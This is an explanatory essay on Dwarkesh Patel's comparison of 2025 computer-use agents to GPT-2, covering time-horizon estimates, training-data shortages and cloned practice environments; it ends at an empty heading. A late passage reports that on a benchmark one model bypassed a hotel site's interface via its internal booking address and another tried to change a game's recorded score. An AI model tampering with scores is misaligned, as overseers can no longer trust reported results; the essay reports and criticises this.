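# Dwarkesh Patel's comparison of computer-use agents to GPT-2

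## What did Patel claim about computer use, and why GPT-2?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by looking at a screen and clicking, scrolling and typing. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that such agents were in "the GPT 2 era". GPT-2 was a 2019 language model that could produce a coherent page of text on some tries but produced muddled or repetitive text on others. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish.

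Patel is known for long interviews with AI researchers and says he is not one himself. He made the comparison in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2 June 2025), an essay on when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do roughly any intellectual work a person can. His guests' estimates ranged from two to twenty years away. At the long end, Ege Erdil of the company Mechanize expected a full replacement for a remote worker around 2045. Most of the essay concerns continual learning, the ability to keep improving at a job after training ends, which Patel thought current models lacked. Computer use gets a shorter section and one of the two dated predictions at the end.

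### How an agent works and how it learns

A computer-use agent runs in a loop. Software takes a screenshot and passes it to a model along with the user's instruction. The model outputs an action, such as a click at a point on the screen or text to type. The software performs the action and takes a new screenshot, and the loop repeats. Finding an invoice in an email account might take a dozen turns, and an early mistake, such as opening the wrong year's folder, can spoil every later step.

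The model behind the agent learns in two main ways. In pretraining, it learns by predicting a large body of existing data, called the pretraining corpus. A language model's corpus is text, and the model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries a task many times, and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The model practices in an RL environment, which developers can reset and which includes a task and an automatic check of the result. Learners differ in sample efficiency, which is how little data or practice they need to acquire a skill.

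Pretraining gives a model much more feedback than RL does. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, explained why in Patel's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, the May 2025 interview that the essay replies to. In pretraining, the model gets a signal at every token, in proportion to the probability it gave the actual next token, so it can learn even from a poor guess. RL rewards are sparse, so after a whole game of chess the only signal may be whether the player won. Bricken's colleague Sholto Douglas added that a model has to succeed at least sometimes, or it has no reward to learn from. Pretraining helps because a pretrained model can already do some of the task when RL begins.

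The comparison uses three language models as reference points. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed that it could do a new language task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. GPT-4, from March 2023, accepted images as well as text and scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

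### The forecast he was answering

At the time of the interview, Douglas was working on scaling up RL at Anthropic, and Bricken on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. According to Patel's essay, they expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026, and the test was whether an AI could handle the request "Go do my taxes." The agent would search the user's email, Slack messages and Amazon orders, write to anyone who still owed an invoice, gather the receipts and separate business expenses from private ones. It would ask the user about doubtful cases, then file Form 1040, the individual income tax return, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

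The two men were more hedged in the interview. Asked whether an agent could apply three effects in sequence in Photoshop in May 2026, Douglas answered "Totally", and he gave the same answer about booking flights. He expected an agent to be able to click through TurboTax, a tax-filing program, but not to do someone's taxes on its own "with a high degree of trust". When Patel moved the date to the end of 2026, Douglas said "Absolutely" to filling out receipts for company expense reports. He thought an agent could do the whole tax job, inbox included, "if someone cares about it", meaning that someone at a lab would have to do some RL on interpreting the tax code. He had earlier guessed that this would take one person-month of effort. Bricken also thought the task would be fairly easy once somebody had connected "all the pipes", since the agent would need a memory system and access to all of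 the user's accounts.

Patel was therefore betting against a firmer forecast than the one he had heard. If no agent can do a person's taxes at the end of 2026, the forecast as his essay states it will be wrong, but Douglas's will be wrong only if a lab made a serious attempt.

Douglas was confident because he thought computer use resembled software engineering, where RL was already working well. Developers can turn a screen into tokens, and models can already pick out objects in an image and reason about difficult ideas. The only difference he acknowledged was that computer use is "slightly harder" to fit into a feedback loop than maths or code, where a program can check the answer. He admitted that a year earlier he had expected agents to be "a little bit better at computer use" by now. He called the slow progress a temporary lapse and attributed it to labs' priorities. Labs were short of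 people, coding was more valuable and easier to make progress on, and researchers preferred working on tests they found impressive, such as a hard mathematics competition, to building a spreadsheet.

He also said that if agents were not even reasonably robust by about May 2026, he would be "extremely surprised" and would lengthen his timeline, unless the labs had kept everyone on software engineering. He called that exception his "escape patch". It is hard to rule out, because an outsider can rarely tell whether a lab failed at something or neglected it.

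During the interview, Patel had tried a harsher comparison, to a 2007 language model trained on two trillion tokens. That model looks far-sighted in retrospect, but it came long before the techniques and computing power that made such models useful. Patel asked why computer use in 2025 should not be at the same point. By the time he wrote the essay, he had switched to GPT-2, which came twelve years after the 2007 model.

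### Three reasons for doubt

Patel first argues that computer-use agents need long rollouts. In RL the reward comes at the end of an attempt, so longer tasks delay feedback. He gives a figure of two hours of computer use before anyone can see whether the agent succeeded. In a hypothetical 1,000 hours of machine time, a model practising one-minute maths problems would get 60,000 scored attempts, while one practising two-hour office tasks would get 500. Patel adds that agents must process images and video, which take more computing than text even without the longer rollouts. He concludes only that this "should slow down progress".

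Both Anthropic researchers had already answered parts of this. Douglas had told Patel of the cost of images, "it's not that bad". He conceded that length was "one of the big complexities", but thought that for many tasks labs could run enough rollouts in parallel. That shortens the wait for feedback but doesn't reduce the computation each rollout needs. Bricken said that people who learn a long task break it down and rehearse the difficult parts, and he expected models to do the same once they were good enough at the basics. If he is right, an agent could practise telling a business dinner from a private one without working through two hours of bookkeeping each time.

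Patel's second argument is about data. He writes that there is no large pretraining corpus of multimodal computer use, which would combine images of screens with text and actions, whereas language models could be trained on the internet. To illustrate the problem, he borrows a thought experiment from *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) about training GPT-4 on all the text data available in 1980. They argue that even with enough computing power, there would be far too little to learn from.

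Erdil and his co-authors made the comparison about software engineering, which Douglas cited as the field where training already worked. Patel applies it to computer use, where he thinks models have had much less practice. Erdil and his co-authors also wanted to fix the shortage by recording professionals at work and then building richer RL environments, and the stated business of their company, Mechanize, was to remove that bottleneck. Douglas partly agreed about the value of such data. He said in the interview that if a lab could "pre-train on every screen in America", it could probably design very different RL tasks from those that the existing internet allows.

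Patel himself raises three possible ways around the shortage. Training on text alone may already teach a model a lot about how user interfaces work. RL may be so sample-efficient that little data is needed. Or models may be good enough at programming to generate millions of toy interfaces and practise on those. He replies to the first two that he has seen no public evidence that models now need less data, especially in a domain where they have had little practice. He refers the reader to his final argument for the third.

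That argument is about how long it takes to make ideas work. The RL method in the R1 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek looks simple from a distance, since it trains the model on maths and coding problems whose answers a computer can check. Yet by Patel's count, two years passed between the launch of GPT-4 and the release of o1, OpenAI's first model of this kind. He concedes that it is "hilariously arrogant" to call the work easy, and says that this is his point. If such a simple idea needed so much engineering and so many abandoned alternatives, people are probably underestimating how hard computer use is, since it is messier and has less data.

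Patel's figure of two years slightly overstates the gap, which was eighteen months. Willison (2023), a programmer who logs AI news on his blog, quoted the GPT-4 announcement on 14 March 2023, and OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. The shorter gap weakens the argument somewhat but does not remove it. A larger difficulty is that the time between two products does not show how much of it was spent solving the problem and how much was spent on other work. If labs were overstretched, as Douglas says, that would produce the same delay.

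### The GPT-2 passage

Later in the essay, under the tax prediction, Patel writes, "I think we’re in the GPT 2 era for computer use." But he adds that there is no pretraining corpus for it, that rewards are far sparser than they were for language, that each task runs far longer, and that the models have to work with "action primitives they’re unfamiliar with". Action primitives are an agent's basic moves, here clicks, scrolls and keystrokes, whereas a language model only has to write.

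Patel then lists factors that might speed up progress. The underlying model is "decently smart" and may already have learned useful patterns in how computer tasks go, an advantage that the builders of GPT-2 did not start with. Computing power and the number of AI researchers are also far greater than in 2019. Patel doesn't estimate how much each factor matters, but he concludes that on balance "it might even out".

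The missing corpus is probably the strongest reason to expect slow progress. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it wrote that the model's capabilities seemed to come mainly from pretraining, and that the later round of RL from human feedback did not improve its exam results. Without a comparable corpus, most of the improvement in computer use from GPT-2 to GPT-4 level would have to come from something else.

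Patel says that preparing a small business's taxes "feels like for computer use what GPT 4 was for language", and he notes that getting from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took four years. Before computer use reaches that level, he expects "really cool computer use demos in 2026 and 2027", which he likens to GPT-3, a model he calls "super cool, but not that practically useful". The table compares his dates with those that would result if computer use started in June 2025 and progressed at the same pace as the language models.

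| Language model | Time since GPT-2 | Counterpart in computer use | Patel's date | Date at the pace of language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | – | Agents of the day | Mid-2025 | June 2025 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 15 months | Impressive demonstrations | 2026 and 2027 | September 2026 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 49 months | Small-business taxes | 2028 | July 2029 |

Four years from the middle of 2025 is the middle of 2029, so Patel's 2028 is earlier than the precedent implies. The gap is about seven months if he meant the end of 2028 and a year and a half if he meant the beginning, but he does not say which. One commenter on the version that Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) published, who had worked on the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, took him to mean the end of 2028 and put his own rough equivalent early that year. The calculation also depends on when the "era" began.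 If agents reached the GPT-2 stage in the autumn of 2024, the four years end in late 2028 and the discrepancy disappears. Either way, Patel lists four obstacles that language models did not face, yet his date is no later than their pace implies, so he must be giving considerable weight to the factors that would speed up progress.

### What would count, and at what odds

To pass the tax test, an AI must do the taxes for Patel's small business "end-to-end", as well as a competent general manager could in a week. That includes hunting down receipts across different websites, working out what is missing, emailing people back and forth for invoices, filling out the form and sending it to the IRS. An agent that fills out the form but needs someone else to collect the paperwork would not pass.

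This is a larger job than "Go do my taxes" in the Anthropic forecast, where the agent had to produce one individual's return and could consult the user on doubtful cases. Patel doesn't say whether his AI may ask such questions, though in the interview he had treated asking them as part of doing the job well. He also doesn't set an error rate. When Douglas asked how many of America's tax returns he would get wrong himself, Patel answered that he would succeed "at the median" and was asking the same of the AI. Nor does he specify how the AI must do the work. A system that fetched most of the records through direct software connections and rarely used a screen would seem to pass, even though Patel offered the test as a milestone for computer use.

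Patel's 50/50 bet was on 2028, meaning that he thought the agent as likely to arrive later as to arrive by then. He described his probability distributions as "super wide". Yet he also states flatly that the models of 2026 and 2027 will not manage a week-long, involved project on a computer, which is inconsistent with a wide distribution centred on 2028, since that has to leave some chance that they will. The distribution stretches further on the late side. Patel held that the computing power used in training, which had been growing more than fourfold a year, could not keep growing that fast beyond 2030 because of limits on chips, electricity and money. He therefore expected the yearly chance of AGI to drop sharply after that, and wrote that if his bets came out late, the world might look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

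Patel claims that computer-use agents are at the GPT-2 stage, then adds, after a "But", that the lack of a pretraining corpus is a reason progress from there could take longer than it did for language. His argument is often shortened to say that agents are at the GPT-2 stage because they lack such a corpus. That version also gets GPT-2 wrong, since the model had a corpus of eight million web pages and owed its abilities to it. The missing corpus is a difference between computer use in 2025 and language in 2019. Patel gives much less support for the similarity, offering only his judgement that the agents of the day were "pretty bad" and his sense of how far they were from doing his taxes.

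## Were computer-use agents in 2025 really at the GPT-2 stage?

Patel's phrase could mean that agents in 2025 were about as good at using a computer as GPT-2 was at using language, that they were about as many years from being useful, or that their training had as much room to grow. The agents were well ahead of GPT-2 in ability. But doing a business's taxes was a bigger step up for them than GPT-4 was from GPT-2, and developers could not scale up the underlying model nearly as much in the time Patel allowed.

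### How good the agents were

GPT-2 drew attention because it could attempt tasks that nobody had trained it to do. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) reported that it had an F1 score of 55 on a reading comprehension test where people score 89. F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. GPT-2 equalled or beat three of four older systems that had learned from more than 127,000 example questions, but it often used crude shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage.

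It did much worse on other tasks. Its summaries of news articles got details wrong, such as how many cars had crashed, and barely outscored three random sentences from the article on the standard measure. Its translations from English into French scored slightly below word-by-word substitution, and it answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. Radford and colleagues wrote that its performance was "still far from use-able" for practical purposes.

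The nearest equivalent for computer use is OSWorld, a test of short tasks in real software. According to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, the best systems scored a little over 40%, while people scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds per task. So agents reached a bit more than half the human score, while GPT-2 had reached about 60% of the human score in reading comprehension. But F1 gives credit for partly correct answers, and reading comprehension was GPT-2's best test. In summarising and translating, it was roughly level with methods that involve no understanding. On OSWorld, the best agents did much better than an agent that clicked at random, which would complete almost none of the tasks.

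Researchers at METR, a nonprofit institute in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, devised a measure that allows a more direct comparison. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed professionals on most of them. They then ran each model about eight times per task and fitted a curve:

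p = σ(β(log h − log t))

p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number into a probability. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero, so p is one half.

GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, enough for single-step questions such as which of four files is a shell script. METR first estimated GPT-4's horizon at 5.4 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, lowered the estimate to 3.5 minutes, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes.

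METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, using published test scores. As of March 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions, and about 100 minutes on METR's own tasks. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. Dividing 100 minutes by those ratios gives 1 to 2.5 minutes, which is between the horizons of GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, and GPT-4.

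| System | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 36 seconds |
| Computer-use agents (March 2025) | about 1 to 2.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes |

Combining the extremes of both ranges gives 30 seconds to 5 minutes, so the agents could have been anywhere from slightly below GPT-3.5 to slightly above GPT-4. METR also estimated that computer use was about two years behind the other fields and improving at a similar rate. Two years before March 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.

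These figures are rough. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it took the value of β from software tasks, and it described its uncertainty about OSWorld as high. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, reports that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes, close to the estimates for GPT-4 and the agents. The figures are too rough to show which of the two models the agents were closer to. But the central estimate would have to be at least 30 times too high for the agents to have been at GPT-2's level.

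Patel could fairly object that METR's scale measures language models on software tasks, whereas he was thinking of how useful they were with language. GPT-4 did well on a bar exam despite a horizon of a few minutes. He called the agents "bad", and they were bad for anyone who wanted to hand over real work. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If the same holds for computer use, agents in early 2025 succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person 10 to 40 seconds. GPT-2 was similarly useless for practical work, but it was much less capable than these agents.

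### How far they had to go

Patel allowed about three years for the tax job. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, expected agents to take much longer. When Patel interviewed him in October 2025 for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy called this "the decade of agents", in response to industry talk of a "year of agents". He said that agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use computers and couldn't remember what someone had told them. Patel asked why this would take ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy said the problems seemed solvable but difficult, and "it just feels like a decade to me", an intuition he based on about 15 years of seeing how predictions in the field turned out.

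Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that a decade "seems like an eternity". He thought that intelligence was no longer the main obstacle and that agents lacked context and some specific skills, "especially around computer use details". Much of this looked "eminently solvable quickly" to him if someone put in the work. He agreed with Karpathy that researchers had often tried to build agents too soon, but he thought a capability tends to follow quickly once the groundwork for it exists. He also expected AI progress to accelerate, whereas he read Karpathy as expecting it to continue at about its past rate.

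Patel and Karpathy were partly talking about different things. As Willison pointed out, Karpathy's "agent" is something like an employee or an intern. Mowshowitz conceded that ten years would be "slow but less crazy" as a forecast for full AGI. Patel made a separate prediction about something close to Karpathy's agent. In the essay as Dwarkesh Podcast published it, he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a human does. Karpathy's ten-year forecast ends only three years later and is compatible with an agent doing someone's taxes in 2028.

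Some evidence suggests the obstacles were as narrow as Mowshowitz thought. METR cites OSWorld's analysis of 550 failed attempts, which found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The agent had often planned the right steps and then missed the button. Clicking accurately is the kind of skill a lab can train directly. But horizons were also short on WebArena, a test in which agents can read a web page's underlying structure instead of finding things by sight, so poor aim probably isn't the whole explanation.

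METR's scale also suggests how far the agents were from doing the tax job. Patel compared the AI with a manager who has a week, which is about 40 working hours, or 2,400 minutes. The agents' horizon was 1 to 2.5 minutes, so it would have to double ten or eleven times to reach that. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4 it doubled about seven times. Patel's analogy therefore understates both how good the agents already were, by comparing them to GPT-2, and how much they still had to improve, by comparing the tax job to GPT-4.

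A week may be too high an estimate. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task counts as long only if it can't easily be split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks. An agent can look for each receipt separately, but to work out which ones are missing it has to keep track of the whole year's accounts. On the other hand, METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatically checked results, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. A small business's paperwork is messy, and some of it depends on other people answering their email.

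### How much training could still grow

GPT-2 was small and had plenty to gain from more computing power. Radford and colleagues trained four sizes of the model, and performance improved steadily with size. Even the largest was still improving with more training on the same text.

By a rough estimate, OpenAI used 6,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as GPT-2. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and the compute needed to process each token grows roughly in proportion to parameters. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4, so the estimate assumes that training compute grew fourfold a year over the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, slightly below the rate Patel gives for leading models. That adds about a fiftyfold increase. The true total is probably higher, because GPT-3 was also trained on much more text than GPT-2.

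The agents of 2025 already ran on some of the largest models in existence. If training compute grew fourfold a year, it would increase 64-fold by the middle of 2028. A 6,000-fold increase would take more than six years and finish after 2030, when Patel expected growth on this scale to end.

However, developers trained these agents on top of language models that already knew far more than GPT-2 did, a head start that Patel acknowledged. At OpenAI, Karpathy had worked on an earlier agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, as part of a project called Universe. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he said that the work came "way too early". The agent had no language model behind it, so it pressed keys and clicked more or less blindly and hardly ever earned a reward it could learn from. If computer use ever had a stage as primitive as GPT-2, Universe is a better candidate than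 the agents Patel was describing.

RL on computer tasks is the part of training that could still grow enormously. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab spent 1% of its training compute on it in 2025. Raising that share to half would increase it fiftyfold without a larger budget. If the budget also grew 64-fold by mid-2028, the total increase would be 3,200-fold, not far short of the increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

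It might not bring as much improvement, because RL gives a model so much less feedback than pretraining does. The lab can also raise the share from 1% to half only once. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar point about software tasks. It estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once RL makes up a sizeable part of compute spending.

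### What one precedent can tell a forecaster

Patel's comparison is most accurate as a claim about usefulness, because agents in 2025 could produce a good demonstration but few people could rely on them. As a description of ability, it was off by at least one generation of models, and probably two. It also supports his 2028 date less than it seems to. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, time horizons doubled about every seven months. At that pace, agents with time horizons of 1 to 2.5 minutes in March 2025 would reach 40 hours in about 2031. To reach 40 hours by 2028, they would have to match the faster pace that METR measured on software tasks from 2024.

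Language models went from "far from use-able" to widely useful in four years, so 2028 was a reasonable date to consider. But a single case can't show how much the pace varies between fields, and METR found that it varied a great deal, as the table shows. The dates assume that each pace stays constant, and they mark when an agent would succeed half the time.

| Pace taken from | Horizon doubles every | Agents reach a 40-hour task |
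|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | 3 months | around the end of 2027 |
| Software tasks since 2024 | 4 months | second half of 2028 |
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 7 months | 2031 |
| Tesla's self-driving software | 20 months | 2041 to 2043 |

Computer use could plausibly resemble any of these. Like contest mathematics, it runs on machines that can make many attempts at once, but it also requires a system to act on what it sees over a long period, as driving does, and one mistake can ruin the result. METR had hardly any data on fields where horizons were still so short, and said it did not know whether those fields would catch up or stagnate.

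## Is a shortage of training data what holds computer use back?

A shortage of recorded examples of people using computers holds agents back, but it is probably no longer the main obstacle. Developers have found several ways to make or replace the missing examples, and by June 2026 Patel was instead stressing that agents can't easily practise on real websites.

### Why text was a special case

A language model learns to produce text by imitating examples, and the web is full of them, from recipes to forum answers. A computer-use agent has to produce clicks and keystrokes, and almost nobody records those along with the screens they changed. A spreadsheet posted online, for example, shows the finished table but not the clicks that built it. In *Computer Use* (2025), Yu Su of Ohio State University extends the point to knowledge work in general. A research paper shows the outcome of reading,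 experimenting and starting over, but an agent has to learn the process.

The closest thing to a training corpus for computer use is screen recordings, mostly tutorials. They show a page changing but don't record which key or button changed it. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) lists computer use, robotics and video games among the fields where public data lacks labels for actions.

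Video also takes many tokens to process, and the number depends on how often the model samples a frame. In a footnote to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel puts an hour of video at about a million tokens. Standard Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, says in the announcement of its own agent, *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, that ordinary models use a million tokens on one minute of video at 30 frames a second. The two figures are compatible, because that minute contains 1,800 frames, as does an hour sampled once every two seconds.

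GPT-2 learned from roughly 10 billion tokens of text, if a token averages four characters. At Patel's rate, a screen corpus with as many tokens would run for 10,000 hours but contain far fewer examples of what an agent has to produce. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes 23 hours of recordings with 20,282 labelled actions, or about 900 an hour. At that density, 10,000 hours would contain about 9 million actions, whereas GPT-2 was trained to predict nearly every one of its 10 billion tokens.

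*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed its agents only three screenshots at a time because using more made training less efficient. An agent doing someone's taxes this way would have to rely on its notes for any receipt it saw more than a few clicks ago.

### What models already know about interfaces

Patel granted in 2025 that training on text might already teach a model how interfaces work. This is plausible, since the web contains software manuals, help forums and web page code, which often includes a name for each button. Wang and colleagues found that agents improved when their training also included material unrelated to operating a computer, such as mathematics problems and questions about pictures.

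This knowledge does not make a reliable agent. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Alibaba's general model for text and images. In a test built from recorded tasks, it chose an acceptable next step 67% of the time, but it completed only 5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld. Accumulating errors could explain much of the gap. An agent that gets each step right 67% of the time has about a 4% chance of getting eight steps right in a row. The two tests use different tasks, and an agent can sometimes recover from a mistake, so the close match between 4% and 5% is partly luck. Still, a model that has read about software seems to have a fair idea of what to click next but to need something more to finish a job.

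### Making the missing data

Wang and colleagues paid people to install a recorder on their own computers and carry out tasks. Their dataset covers 22,625 tasks in more than 140 applications and 190 websites. One model's score on OSWorld rose from 9.8% to 18.5% when the researchers increased the number of recorded tasks from 7,000 to 27,000, even though most of the added tasks came from Windows and Mac computers and OSWorld runs on Ubuntu, a version of Linux.

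But a model trained on about 27,000 recordings, with no explanation of the clicks, completed only 4.4% of OSWorld's tasks. The higher scores came after the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write out the reasoning behind each step, including how to notice and correct mistakes. They also changed other parts of the training, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to the added reasoning. The result still supports Su's point about process. It also supports Patel's critics, because a language model that learned from ordinary text could supply much of what the recordings lacked.

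Paying people to record themselves is slow, so other researchers have turned to existing video. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method with the game Minecraft. They recorded a small amount of play along with the players' key presses and mouse movements. They trained a model on these recordings to infer which action a player had taken, then used it to label a huge collection of ordinary gameplay videos. Inferring an action is easier than choosing one, because the labelling model is also given the video from after the action. If a "K" appears on the screen, someone probably pressed the K key. Agents trained on the labelled videos learned to make diamond tools, which can take a proficient player more than 20 minutes.

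Lu and colleagues applied the method to 39,000 YouTube tutorials and extracted 1.52 million steps, or 26 billion tokens. Their starting model completed 4.5% of OSWorld's tasks. Training on human demonstrations raised the score to 9.3%, and training on the videos before the demonstrations raised it to 15.8%. With half of the video data, the score was 13.3%, so the first half added four points and the second half added about two and a half.

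The labels were also unreliable. Reviewers judged about two-thirds of 500 inferred actions plausible. The labelling model did worst on single key presses, finding only 8% of them in one test, because a keyboard shortcut often leaves little trace on the screen. Wang and colleagues started with the same model and reached 28% using about 38,000 human recordings and written reasoning. They trained on roughly six times as many tokens, so the comparison is not fair, but it suggests that careful demonstrations help more than a larger number of inferred actions.

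Standard Intelligence has assembled a much larger dataset. The company paid contractors for 40,000 hours of labelled recordings, trained a labelling model on them, and used it to label 11 million hours of screen video. It trained its agent, FDM-1, on part of that collection. At 900 actions an hour, the full collection would contain about 10 billion actions, roughly the number of tokens in GPT-2's training data. The comparison is crude, and probably little of the video shows bookkeeping.

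Standard Intelligence says this has moved computer use "from a data-constrained regime to a compute-constrained one". The company has a financial interest in that claim, which it repeated in *A Brief Fundraising Update* when announcing $75 million from investors to pay for more compute. Its evidence is internal tests and demonstrations, such as shaping a gear in a 3D design program. In the tests, the agent learned to move the mouse and operate interfaces better from video with inferred labels than from the contractors' recordings. But it improved more slowly on the inferred labels at typing and understanding words, which make up most of tax paperwork. FDM-1 also started without a pretrained language model, so it lacked the head start that Patel thought might offset the missing corpus.

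Paul and Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters in April 2026 that Meta was installing software on US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with occasional snapshots of the screen. An internal memo said that Meta's models still struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Meta paused the programme on 22 June, after it emerged that anyone at the company could read the sensitive data. The data reportedly included private conversations (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the tracking, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). In September the programme was still suspended, and Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the data.

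Meta was willing to quarrel with its employees over these recordings, which is good evidence that a leading developer still found training data scarce in 2026. The dispute also helps explain why the shortage persists. A log of someone's working day contains passwords and private messages, whereas people who wrote for the web usually meant to publish.

### Practising on copies

An agent that can practise needs fewer examples to copy, because its own attempts provide training data. For computer use, an RL environment is often a clone of a real website or program. Epoch AI describes a clone of Excel in which the agent has to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and a grader compares the result with a correct one. One such clone can support hundreds of tasks.

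Some start-ups build such copies as a business. *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025), a New York Times story published in The Star, reports that lawyers for United Airlines found a near-perfect replica of the airline's booking site and demanded its removal. Div Garg, whose company had built the replica, renamed it "Fly Unified". According to SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, replicating websites takes so much routine programming that AI labs have outsourced much of it. Some of this work is becoming cheaper. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a free platform with a lightweight imitation of OSWorld's desktop and more than 30,000 automatically checked tasks, and reported that RL on it improved several openly available models.

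In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described "an entire supply chain" of companies building environments that teach models to navigate a browser or use Excel for financial modelling, and he saw this industry as a sign of weakness. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job, this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close. He also cited a rough estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, drawn from the test scores of OpenAI's reasoning models, that a gain comparable to one GPT generation would require about a million times more RL compute. If that held for computer use, the 3,200-fold increase imagined earlier for mid-2028 would fall far short of what such a gain requires.

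His dilemma is about AGI, however, and computer use could improve a great deal without AGI. Patel accepted that training models in advance on common tools such as browsers makes sense, but he objected that most jobs also depend on knowledge particular to one company. Doing a small business's taxes takes both kinds of knowledge, since the email program and the tax form are standard, but the suppliers' websites and the owner's habits are not.

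Clones can replace a corpus only if the skills agents learn on them carry over to the originals, which Su lists as an open question. Every website has its own rules. One shop asks for a login before the address and payment, while another takes payment first and offers an account afterwards. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* therefore says that a practice environment must reproduce the underlying system's behaviour as well as its interface. Browser Use, a company that makes browser agents, trains on the live web instead. In *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use*, Yue concedes that clones are reproducible and easy to check but complains about how much they leave out.

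### Going around the screen

An agent can also avoid the graphical interface. Many programs accept commands from other software through an application programming interface (API), and models have been trained on enormous amounts of code. An agent that writes a script to fetch a year's invoices doesn't need training examples of people clicking through them.

Agents already do this without being told to. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) describes how models behaved on OSWorld 2.0, a newer test with tasks that take people an hour or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was asked to book a hotel suite. It read the website's source code, found the internal address that handles reservations and sent the booking there. To combine two images in GIMP, a free image editor, it used a Python script instead of the menus. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to play a game but tried to change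 the recorded score.

Steelman Labs argues that such workarounds don't carry over to real interface work. Some software can only be operated through its screen, and bypassing the screen can have side effects the designers never planned for. Taking a website's code apart is also harder and more expensive than clicking a button, and the company thinks models do it because they are poor at clicking. It cites WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that people complete more than 95% of the time and models complete far less often. The company is developing a separate model to handle the mouse and keyboard, so it would benefit if customers agreed that larger general models were a dead end.

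The objection has some force, whoever makes it. The hotel site in the test was for practice, and a real one may reject a booking that doesn't come through its own pages. Changing a game's score is cheating, and an agent that treated a tax return the same way would be dangerous. But Steelman Labs offers no experiment showing that agents would do better if they used only the screen. For Patel's tax test, the method doesn't matter as long as the return is right. When an agent can fetch receipts with code, that part of the job becomes programming, for which models have plenty of training data.

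### Patel's revised explanation

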